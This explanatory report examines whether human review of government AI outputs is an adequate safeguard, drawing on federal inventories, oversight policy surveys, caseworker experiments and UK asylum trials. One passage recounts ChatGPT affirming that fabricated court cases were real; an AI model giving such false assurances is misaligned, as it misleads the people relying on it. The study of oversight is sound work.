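# Is human oversight still a sufficient safeguard for government AI?

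## The argument that human review is no longer enough

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank people by risk, to write and summarise documents and, in a few places, to run processes with little human input. Most rules on these uses rely on human oversight, in which a person monitors, checks, overrides or stops an AI system. The usual form is human review, in which an official checks an individual output before or after it takes effect and can change it. Lawmakers often call this official the "human in the loop". Critics now argue that the official can no longer do what the rules assume, and that governments need other safeguards alongside or instead of human review. Others reply that governments have often set up review badly and should improve it.

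### What governments use AI for

Scoring people is the oldest of these uses. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) describes software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that estimates how likely a child is to leave home within two years because of abuse or neglect. Child welfare workers see the estimate when they choose which cases to investigate. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to assess new inmates' potential for misconduct. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, count it among the more alarming federal plans but add that prisons have sorted inmates by statistical prediction for decades.

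The use of AI to draft text spread with language models, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which are trained on text and produce text. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lists summarising clinical data among its uses of AI, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* cites a federal budget official who said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

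Some AI systems, called agents, also carry out a series of actions with tools, without a person approving each one. The Department of Energy is testing AI that would respond on its own to potential safety incidents in nuclear reactors, though Sanders and Schneier note that automatic control of reactors is already well established. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, expects agents to eventually coordinate much of city administration, but his most detailed example is an invented city.

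The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies manage money and technology, publishes a yearly list of the US federal government's AI uses. The 2025 edition, last updated on 14 April 2026, contains 3,611 uses, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact, Government Executive reports. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects. Agencies must test and monitor these systems and offer people an appeal.

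The total is an imperfect measure of the government's AI use. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a rebuild of OMB's file, shows 1,040 uses in deployment, 440 pilots, 1,479 in preparation and 314 retired. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are missing. Much everyday chatbot work is missing too, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify common commercial products on a separate form unless the use was high-impact. Growth figures depend on the baseline. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise since 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive, which starts from a 2024 total of 1,757, puts it at 105%. Some of the rise comes from changed reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase did not reflect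 a major change in actual use.

### What a reviewer is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require human involvement, including slowing a process down and preserving a job. Four purposes matter most in government. A reviewer may reduce errors, and may also catch cases where a correctly applied rule gives the wrong result for a particular person. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes an Arkansas algorithm that cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". A named official gives the person affected someone to hold accountable, and can give the reasons a refused applicant needs to contest the refusal.

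A person overseeing an AI system can serve one of these purposes without serving another. An official who signs off on a decision can be held responsible for it even if they caught no errors, which can be unfair to them. Crootof and colleagues cite a US Navy destroyer that collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. A confusing navigation system had let the crew transfer steering control without noticing, yet the Navy charged the captain with homicide and went on to install a modified version of the system on its other destroyers. The three scholars argue that nobody can judge whether the person improves anything until lawmakers say what they want the person to do.

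"Checking" is also a vague word. Suppose a language model summarises a 60-page benefits file and writes that the applicant's income in March was above the limit. An official who reads the whole file and recalculates the income is reproducing the result. An official who opens the March payslip is verifying the result, which means establishing whether it is correct, without having to retrace how the model reached it. An official who reads the summary, finds nothing odd and signs has checked only whether the result is plausible, and will miss any error that seems plausible.

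A presentation on the Colorado General Assembly's website (2025) describes a lawyer named Schwartz who relied on court cases from ChatGPT. He asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered yes. He could have checked them in minutes by looking them up, without knowing anything about how ChatGPT works.

Predictions are harder to check. Nobody can verify today that a new inmate will misbehave next year. A reviewer can recompute the score or compare it with their own hunch, but evidence of whether such scores are accurate comes later, when someone compares the predictions for groups of inmates with what happened.

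### The argument in four steps

The case against relying on human review runs as follows, though few critics defend every part of it.

1. Reviewers cannot reproduce the reasoning by which the system reached its output.
2. Checking an output fully costs about as much as doing the work by hand.
3. So either the review becomes nominal, or the savings that justified the system vanish.
4. Other safeguards can do the job: logs (automatic records of a system's inputs, outputs, version and actions), audits of the system against set standards, written assessments of its likely harms, and public participation.

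The claim about reasoning has good support. Brookings notes that an administrator can trace an unexpected result from an ordinary database step by step, but when an AI system suggests denying someone a benefit, its reasoning may be harder to explain or reproduce. The Regulatory Review points out that there is no guarantee that the reason a model gives is the one it used, which is a problem under US law because agencies are expected to give reasons for what they do. An article in the Harvard JOLT Digest, a law publication, gives the example of a hospital that buys a tumour detector because it picks up patterns no doctor can see.

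A reviewer who cannot reproduce a result may well be able to verify it, as a doctor can by ordering a biopsy. Some scoring tools only add up points from a form, so a clerk can redo the sum. Nobody could ever replay a human official's thinking either. The Regulatory Review accepts that courts deal with this by policing the procedures agencies follow, but doubts that they should be as lenient with AI, since agencies can do without AI but not without people. For language models and large statistical systems, the claim that reviewers cannot reproduce results looks largely sound. But it does little to show that human review is insufficient unless verifying the results is also impossible or too expensive.

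*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), which collects practitioners' reports from software engineering, found that oversight sometimes takes more effort than the AI saves. Routine code needs little inspection, while code for intricate business rules may need several rounds of review and some rework. Casework differs from software engineering, but benefit rules are also intricate, so reviewing AI output there may take similar effort.

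The claim about cost fails wherever an answer takes less work to check than to produce. A quotation, for example, may take an hour to find but a moment to confirm. Good design can make this true of more outputs. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, found that reviewers had no basis for checking less than 100% of a plain tool's output. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share that needed review to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. When the tool also had to check itself, the share fell only to 44%, the wait grew 2.3 times longer, and errors exceeded the limit.

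With risk scores, by contrast, Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one, and that agencies adopt prediction software because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to control its quality. The second step of the argument therefore looks strong for scores and uneven for drafts, where much depends on how many statements refer to something a reader can look up.

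*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes institutions that have more to review than they can handle. They keep approving applications at the old rate with little examination, and some reviewers rely on an applicant's affiliation or reputation, which disadvantages applicants who have neither. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, attributes weak review to working conditions as much as to psychology, because deferring to the machine is reasonable for an official facing time pressure and output targets.

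This dilemma assumes that saving time is the only benefit of AI, but an agency that adopts it for consistency or accuracy may be content to save no time. It also assumes that the agency must either check everything thoroughly or pretend to, but simple arithmetic shows that there are many levels of checking in between.

### The arithmetic of checking

Let *h* be the time a case takes by hand and *d* the time it takes with AI before any checking. Let *s* be the share of cases that officials check and *c* the time per check. Then:

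time saved per case = *h* − *d* − *s*·*c*

Let *e* be the system's error rate and *k* the share of errors that a check catches. If officials pick the cases at random:

errors left = *e*·(1 − *s*·*k*)

In a hypothetical example, a case takes 60 minutes by hand and 5 with AI, and a proper check takes another 40. The AI gets 5% of cases wrong, and a check catches 60% of those errors. Checking every case saves 15 minutes per case compared with working by hand, and leaves 20 errors per 1,000 cases. Checking a tenth of cases saves an average of 51 minutes per case but leaves 47 errors per 1,000.

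| Way of checking (invented figures) | Minutes per check | Errors caught per check | Minutes saved per case | Errors left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case, properly | 40 | 60% | 15 | 20 |
| One case in ten, at random | 40 | 60% | 51 | 47 |
| One case in ten, picked so that the tenth holds half the errors | 40 | 60% | 51 | 35 |
| Every case, at a glance | 5 | 10% | 50 | 45 |

The last row shows nominal review, in which an official glances at every file. This saves about as much time, and leaves about as many errors, as properly checking one file in ten, but it puts an official's approval on every file. Choosing carefully which files to check helps more, provided that the tool gives some signal of where it is likely to be wrong. The citations and confidence statements in *The Checking Problem* were meant to provide that signal.

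The savings disappear only when a check takes as long as *h* − *d*, here 55 minutes. If checks are shorter, an agency has to weigh the extra time against the errors caught. Checking all cases instead of a tenth takes another 600 hours per 1,000 cases and catches 27 more errors, or about 22 hours per error. That is little time to spend catching a wrongly refused home-care claim, but an absurd amount for a clumsy phrase in an internal memo.

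The formulas leave out the errors that officials make by hand and the time lost later when an error is missed. If officials get 4% of cases wrong unaided (another invented figure), full checking does better than the old way of working, and checking a tenth does worse. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes the time lost later in its model and tests it on reviews of drafted briefs. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as 3%, though the true rate was 30%, 29 of 40 reviews looked nothing up. When the instructions gave the true rate, every review looked something up. The false reassurance saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later, because a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Those minutes come from values assigned in the instructions, so the test illustrates a mechanism and does not measure officials at work. Every review that looked up a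 line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so errors got through only when the review had not looked up such a line.

### What other safeguards can take over

Santoro argues that even good human review comes too late. By the time an official sees an output, someone has already chosen the system's objective, its data and its trade-offs, such as between cost and fairness. A system that works as intended can still send resources to the wrong places. He would set limits before deployment on what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone, and when staff must retrain it or shut it down. FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* recommends audit trails and named officials with the power to suspend a system. Sanders and Schneier want a public comment period and pre-deployment impact assessments, which set out in writing whom a system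 may harm and how to prevent that harm.

Measures of this kind can lower the error rate *e* before any reviewer sees a case, and they can make an agency's leaders accountable. They do much less to protect people in individual cases. A log may later show why a claimant lost home care, but it does not restore that care. Santoro's limits include thresholds that trigger human review, so his scheme still uses human reviewers.

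Documentation can also become a formality. Federal agencies must report the safeguards on their high-impact AI systems, but Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed systems lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics counted 445 high-impact entries, of which 37 list an established human failsafe and 16 list an established appeal process. For each safeguard, the field is blank in 317 entries. An outsider who has only the file cannot tell whether a blank means the safeguard is absent.

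### Green's survey of oversight policies

Green makes the fullest case for moving control from the reviewer to the institution. He collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten texts on American risk scoring in criminal justice and child welfare. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm gives a particular result, which is human review in the narrower sense.

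Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven require "meaningful" human input, but none of those seven defines the word precisely.

The first of two flaws Green finds is that the policies have little evidence behind them. A ban on "solely" automated decisions may stop applying once a person is involved at all, so it can even encourage rubber-stamping. Letting officials override the algorithm helps little if they tend to do so in the wrong cases, as most studies he cites suggest. On requirements for meaningful human input, he reports that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, persists after training.

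The other flaw is that, if review does not work, a rule requiring it makes systems that should not be in use look acceptable and shifts blame onto the people who operate them. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false face-recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green blames the people who chose the system, which the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time. He is equally critical of the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing so long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green asks why judges should use a score that may not change any decision.

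Involving an official in a decision can take a federal AI system out of the higher-risk category that requires testing, monitoring and appeal. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 federal AI inventories and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk label. For more than half of them, the agency's explanation was that the AI did not form the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that this wording could be a loophole because high-impact AI usually informs a person.

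Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages. An agency must first justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses he would forbid outright, police face recognition among them. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests:

- Where the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone.
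- Where it needs little and the algorithm is good, the algorithm can do most of the work.
- In the mixed cases people decide by default, and the algorithm comes in only if rigorous research shows a benefit.

An agency that relies on human reviewers must also show that they can do the job, first through trials with lay people, then through trials with practitioners, and finally through monitoring after launch. The agency then publishes its justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body approves or rejects it. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology, and on the federal procedure in which agencies publish draft rules and consider public comments.

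His counts cover only the documents he collected. Ten of the fourteen on discretion concern scoring tools that he picked because they were notorious, so the proportions are weak evidence about rules worldwide. More important, he was writing in 2022, mostly about predictions. The argument that judging an output is harder than producing it applies much better to a risk score than to a draft with checkable references. He also grants that robust public participation remains an unsolved problem. He proposes making agencies prove that human reviewers are useful, not removing them.

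### The case for better review

If human review is weak, the answer may be to improve it. Green considers how much it can improve an open empirical question, and sees promise in having officials record a preliminary judgment before they see the algorithm's. In the invented example above, catching 80% of errors instead of 60% would halve the errors left under full checking, from 20 per 1,000 to 10. Green objects that even a perfect reviewer of single outputs cannot fix a system whose purpose is unjust, and would make such a system harder to oppose. That is true, but it concerns which systems a government should adopt, and plenty of government AI has a purpose nobody disputes.

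Crootof and colleagues argue that the law should regulate the person and the machine together, as it already does for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. In the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, operators uncovered a reactor core while an instrument showed an open valve as closed. Better instruments and training for that emergency probably would have helped, while better operators might not have. For a caseworker, the equivalent of a better instrument is a screen that shows the payslip next to the summary.

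The requirements for a competent reviewer are fairly well understood. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier work that names four: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An agency can test for some of these. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes examining how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, their reasons, how long they take, and what training they have had. It warns against relying on the correction rate alone, because a reviewer who changes many outputs may be changing the wrong ones. Spatola would also test whether officials still notice a failure after months of working with a system that is usually right, a test that few productivity figures would replace.

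All of this takes staff time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that people engage more when verification takes less effort or when the consequences of a mistake are more visible to them, so making checks easier may also make them better. However, nearly all its evidence comes from people reviewing suggestions, before agents began to work through long tasks by themselves. Researchers have rarely tested whether the findings apply to agents' actions, which may be complete before anyone reviews them.

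## How well officials catch a system's errors

An official who cannot retrace how a system reached its output may still notice that the output is wrong. The catch rate *k* in the arithmetic of checking measures how often this happens. Researchers can estimate it by showing people wrong outputs and counting how many they correct, but few have done this with language models and people who handle benefits cases. In the most informative recent experiment, caseworkers at nonprofit organisations missed most of the errors. The best evidence on officials at work is more encouraging, but it is older and concerns a risk score. The two groups saw very different information, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

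Reviewers can trust a system too much or too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. An official with automation bias may stop someone's benefits because software wrongly flagged them, or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. An official with algorithm aversion rejects good advice. A fair test of reviewers therefore has to count the correct outputs they wrongly change as well as the errors they catch.

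### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from outreach organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025 for *LLMs in social services*. The caseworkers help people apply for benefits and had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the federal food-aid programme formerly known as food stamps. For one question, they had to decide whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. The researchers based the questions on errors found in official checks of SNAP cases, and two experts confirmed the correct answer to each.

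Thirty-one caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance and chose which would be wrong, so the chatbot was right 53% of the time for some caseworkers and 100% of the time for others. The results therefore do not depend on how good chatbots were in 2025.

Caseworkers who saw the chatbot suggestions got 70% of the questions right on average, compared with 49% for those who didn't. Even suggestions from the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the score to 57%.

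The averages don't show how caseworkers did when a suggestion was wrong. For 35 of the questions, at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The table shows how often caseworkers answered those questions correctly.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
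| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The most troubling result for human review came from the easy questions, where caseworkers gave the right answer three quarters of the time unaided but less than a third of the time after a wrong suggestion. Many evidently gave up an answer they would have reached by themselves. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only four easy questions, but accuracy fell at every level of difficulty.

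When the system's suggestion was wrong, caseworkers still gave the right answer about 19% of the time. If those errors count as caught, *k* was about 19%, compared with the 60% assumed in the previous section's invented example. Random guessing would have got 20% to 25% of the questions right.

The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Even when the chatbot's suggestion was correct, 27% of their answers were wrong. Those with the best chatbots could have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion, but they scored 76%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

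The real chatbot that inspired the study answered 85% of its multiple-choice questions correctly. If a chatbot that accurate faced 1,000 questions like the 35 in the table, caseworkers would, at the rates shown there, correct 28 of its 150 wrong suggestions and replace 230 of its 850 correct ones with wrong answers. They would get about 65% right, far more than the 38% they got right unaided but well below the chatbot's own 85%.

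The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Caseworkers who had agreed more often in the past were more likely to agree again. Years of experience made little difference to their scores, which is a problem for agencies that rely on experienced staff to spot mistakes.

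Applying these results to government offices requires some care. The participants advise applicants, while the officials who decide claims have more training on SNAP and handle fewer programmes. Only about half the questions resembled the participants' daily work. About 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check, although the results for the rest were in the same direction.

The experiment's most important limit is that the researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools, so caseworkers could only compare a suggestion with what they already knew. The experiment therefore measures how well people judge whether an answer is plausible, and it may reveal little about how well officials catch errors when they can look up the rules. Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether citations to the rules would improve accuracy.

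Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* appears to describe the same trial and reports an average accuracy improvement of 40%. It also covers a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, during which use of the chatbot tended to decline. An agency could make a good case for buying the chatbot from the average gain alone, but it could not tell from that figure how its staff would cope with the chatbot's errors.

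### Adjudicators who edit drafts

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with eight government adjudicators who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. They worked on a set of 200 past cases in which the claimant had quit a job. In such cases, the adjudicator often has to ask the claimant or the employer for more detail. A language model suggested topics and drafted questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. Each adjudicator alternated between weeks with the model and weeks without it. Six quality-assurance staff and managers then compared pairs of drafts without knowing how either had been produced.

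There was no clear difference in quality between drafts written with the model and drafts written without it, and the model saved almost no time. Yet all eight adjudicators rated it somewhat or very useful. Like the Los Angeles caseworkers, they were poor judges of how much the AI helped them, so a staff survey is weak evidence that a tool works.

The trial did not measure how well officials catch errors, since the researchers planted no mistakes. A badly chosen follow-up question also does less harm than a wrong decision on a claim. But one of the trial's comparisons suggests that experiments on reviewers may not reflect their daily work. The quality staff preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to those the agency had originally sent in the same cases, by 56% to 26%. Adjudicators in the trial had no backlog, saw all the relevant data on one screen, and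 knew that researchers were studying their work. They may also have been more expert than their colleagues, since the agency had not picked them at random. If officials work more carefully in trials than in their daily work, experiments will tend to overstate how many errors they normally catch.

Two of the adjudicators said that the model often pointed them to topics they would have missed. The quality staff rated their drafts lower than their colleagues' when they worked without the model, but not when they used it. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with the common hope that AI will help weaker staff most. However, staff who depend on a tool for knowledge they lack are poorly equipped to notice when it is wrong. On the hard questions in Los Angeles, which caseworkers knew least about, a correct suggestion tripled the share of right answers, but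 caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 13% of the time.

### How reliance builds up

Both trials were short, but an official may use the same system for years. Spatola reports experiments on the effects of continued use. People relied more and more on systems that gave them direct answers instead of helping them think the problem through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. His article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. The effect is plausible, because an official who has checked many answers and found them all correct may come to see checking as a waste of time.

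Gosciak and colleagues found no general rise in agreement over their 45 questions, but one sitting may be too short for a habit of agreeing to form. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite older experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. For that to happen in an office, officials have to find out about the mistakes, for example by hearing how appeals ended.

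Most of the older experiments on automation bias took place in aircraft cockpits, hospitals and control rooms. They found that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance, and that having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. These findings probably carry over to language models, because they concern the official's situation more than the type of machine. Unlike a tool that outputs only a risk score, a language model can write fluent, persuasive text. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that this may worsen over-reliance by encouraging people to trust the system and think of it as human.

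Officials may also question some outputs more readily than others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) studied this tendency, which they call selective adherence, in public-sector decisions. According to *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), that study indicates that people follow an algorithm's advice more strongly when it matches a stereotype. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a related result from Maryland, where human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations and judges tended to follow those that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

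A single catch rate can therefore hide differences between groups. A review process might correct 60% of errors overall and still let through most of the errors that harm a group officials already suspect. An agency would have to measure *k* separately for different groups to detect this.

### When explanations help

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested an obvious remedy, adding explanations to a model's answers, in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations, meaning details in support of the answer, made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

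An explanation from a language model likely makes readers more confident in an answer without giving them more evidence for it, because the model can produce a convincing explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. A source gives readers something outside the model to check the answer against. Inconsistencies also help by signalling a possible error, but an agency can hardly rely on a model to contradict itself whenever it is wrong.

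According to a Stanford analysis cited by Spatola, explanations reduce over-reliance only when following them takes less mental effort than doing the task unaided and the user has a good reason to scrutinise the output. In the benefits example, a link to the March payslip would meet the first condition. Three paragraphs on how the rules define income probably would not, since reading them critically takes as much knowledge as working out the answer. The second condition depends on the employer, because an official judged on how many cases they close has little reason to open the payslip, even if doing so is easy.

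The system could also state how uncertain it is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarises earlier research in which such statements helped people to spot unreliable advice and rely on it less. But Gosciak and colleagues point out that confidence scores can fail to improve accuracy when people and models make similar mistakes, because the model is confident in the same cases as the person. General warnings may also discourage people from accepting correct suggestions, which would have made the underuse in Los Angeles worse. Of these remedies, sources look the most promising, though they too depend on officials having the time and the will to follow them up.

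### The Allegheny screening tool

In their everyday work, child-protection hotline workers in Allegheny County caught errors made by the software that Green describes. Since August 2016, the software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the family's records with child welfare, the courts and other public services. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home reaches 18, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

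Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries were returning zeros for some of the scores' inputs. Workers had therefore seen wrong scores, most of them close to the correct ones but some far off. Because the county was open about the fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues could study a situation that would have been unethical to create deliberately. They recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done up to December 2017. Their data, which included the period before the launch, covered 11,802 reports.

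Workers sent 66% of the cases labelled mandatory to investigation, and 57% of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault. The difference is modest, and more than half of the wrongly labelled families still faced an investigation, though some may have needed one for reasons the score did not cover.

Workers did much better when a score was too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Later outcomes suggest that they were right, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Workers investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

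Workers may not have noticed anything odd about these scores and may simply have given them little weight. They did not ignore the tool, since the share of cases meriting the mandatory label that they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after its launch. But whether they noticed the errors hardly matters for judging oversight, because a wrong score did limited damage when the worker's decision did not rest on the score alone.

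### What the Allegheny workers had

None of these workers could have reproduced the score, because the tool showed only a number, without an explanation or the data behind it. The caseworkers in Los Angeles, by contrast, saw suggestions in plain English and still missed most of the errors. Being able to follow a system's reasoning seems to matter less than being able to judge the case without the system. This weakens the first step of the argument against human review, which is that the central problem is the inability to reproduce a result.

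De-Arteaga and colleagues, who also spoke to county staff, think that several conditions helped:

- Workers heard the call itself, which was not part of the score.
- They could look up the family's records in the county's data system. The fault had put zeros into the calculation but had left the records intact, so the correct information was still there to find.
- They had time to look.
- They had learned to decide cases before the tool existed.

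The lack of an explanation for the score may also have mattered. A list of the data behind the score might have exposed the fault, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped consulting the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both possible. Because they studied past decisions, they could not change one condition at a time to see which mattered.

The workers were also well placed to catch this error because the score disagreed with records they could open. If the records themselves had been wrong, or if the tool had learned a misleading pattern from them, the workers could have checked the score only against the call.

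Reviewers of language-model output often lack these advantages. A summary is useful because it spares the official from reading the file, but an official who reads only the summary lacks the independent view that the Allegheny workers had. Easy access to the file helps only if the official opens it. As staff retire and new ones join, fewer will have experience of working without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the launch would do as well. Agencies could preserve the skill by having staff decide some cases without the tool, though this would take more time.

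### The conditions of useful review

*Rethinking the Loop* turns such lessons into advice for agencies that administer public benefits. It was published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit that campaigns on digital rights, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports advocates who fight technology-driven benefit cuts. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote it using published research and a workshop with officials, advocates, experts and benefit recipients. They acknowledge that there is little research on what oversight should look like in practice, so agencies still need to test their recommendations.

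One proposal is to increase the time staff spend on oversight as the system produces more decisions. Under this proposal, an agency that falls so far behind that its oversight delays decisions should consider presuming that applicants are eligible. That would shift some of the burden of understaffing, which now falls mostly on applicants, to the agency. An agency that had to pay claims it could not check in time would have a strong reason to hire reviewers.

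Officials should also see the original data, not just the system's analysis of it, and the AI's output should appear next to other information so that officials do not give it too much weight. The Allegheny study strongly supports this. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, like Green, favour having officials make their own judgment before they see the output. They cite an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which wrong advice had less influence on people who had already made a judgment. This would be easy to arrange for a risk score but would make less sense for a summary, since an official who has read the file closely enough to judge the case no longer needs a summary.

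Some of Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's advice about information fits the experiments less well. They would show officials which factors contributed to an output, how the system weighed them and how confident it is. But Kim and colleagues found that supporting details made people trust wrong answers more, and the Allegheny workers did well with only a number. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban themselves warn that unnecessary explanations can do harm, and suggest that agencies experiment. Telling staff the system's overall error rate and its known faults seems safer, if the figures are true. In the test described in *Counting the Bandages*, a falsely low error rate was enough to prevent any lookups in most reviews.

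An agency should state whether an official may overrule the system completely or only adjust its result within a margin, and it should not reward speed. Requiring approval to overrule a system does not always stop officials from doing so. The Allegheny workers declined to investigate about a third of the cases labelled mandatory, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. But officials who have the formal power to overrule a system may not use it, or may be unable to. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that the officers who hear appeals against benefit decisions often defer to the algorithm, and that some cannot reach a different result because the algorithm's criteria have replaced all the others.

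Of the conditions, training has the weakest evidence. The two propose teaching staff with examples of wrong outputs and of cases where other facts should have outweighed the output, but they say it is unclear what the training should contain. Like Green, they cite research in which people still struggled after training. Experience of deciding cases helped in Allegheny, and a short course on the limits of AI cannot replace it.

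Even a reviewer who has all of this sees one case at a time. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a system that regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need. Front-line staff could correct each case, but it would be better for someone with more authority to correct the system. That person needs to see patterns across cases, such as a sudden drop in how often staff overrule the system or a surge of notices about one issue.

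In 2013 Michigan introduced a system called MiDAS to identify fraudulent unemployment claims. Magesh and colleagues report that it led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. The resulting lawsuits have cost the state $75 million, according to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban. It is unclear from these totals how many of the accusations an official had examined first, and so whether human review failed or was missing. An official reviewing a single file might have taken a false accusation for an isolated mistake, while someone watching the total number of accusations would have had a better chance of seeing that the system was at fault.

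## What checking costs: asylum summaries and consultation responses in the United Kingdom

Officials catch more errors when they can compare an output with its source, but comparing takes time. Published figures from two British projects are enough to test the critics' claim that full checking cancels out the time saved. In one, the Home Office, which decides asylum claims, gave caseworkers interview summaries written by a language model. In the other, a government team built Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations. The critics are probably right about the asylum summaries but mostly wrong about Consult, because experts can learn most of what they need to know about its output by checking a small sample.

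### Minutes saved on asylum cases

The transcript of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools that caseworkers tried between May and December 2024. One summarises the transcript, and the other is a chatbot that finds and summarises relevant departmental notes on the countries applicants come from.

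In the first eight-week round, 60 caseworkers used the summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second round, the numbers were 45 and 15. Caseworkers with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes, or 32%, less time reviewing each transcript. That works out to about 49 minutes per transcript with a summary and 72 without one.

However, technical specialists reviewed every summary before caseworkers saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or left information out. Caseworkers then handled those cases in the usual way. The 23 minutes therefore reflect how fast caseworkers work with summaries that have already been checked, and don't include the time specialists spent checking them.

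In the time-saved formula, *h* is about 72 minutes, *d* is 49 and *s* is 1, since the specialists checked everything. The Home Office did not publish *c*, the time per check. Including the 9% of cases without a summary, the average saving before checking was about 21 minutes, so the pilot saved staff time overall only if specialists took less than 21 minutes to check each summary. That seems unlikely for a thorough check, because finding an omission means reading the transcript, and 50 pages of 300 words each take an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

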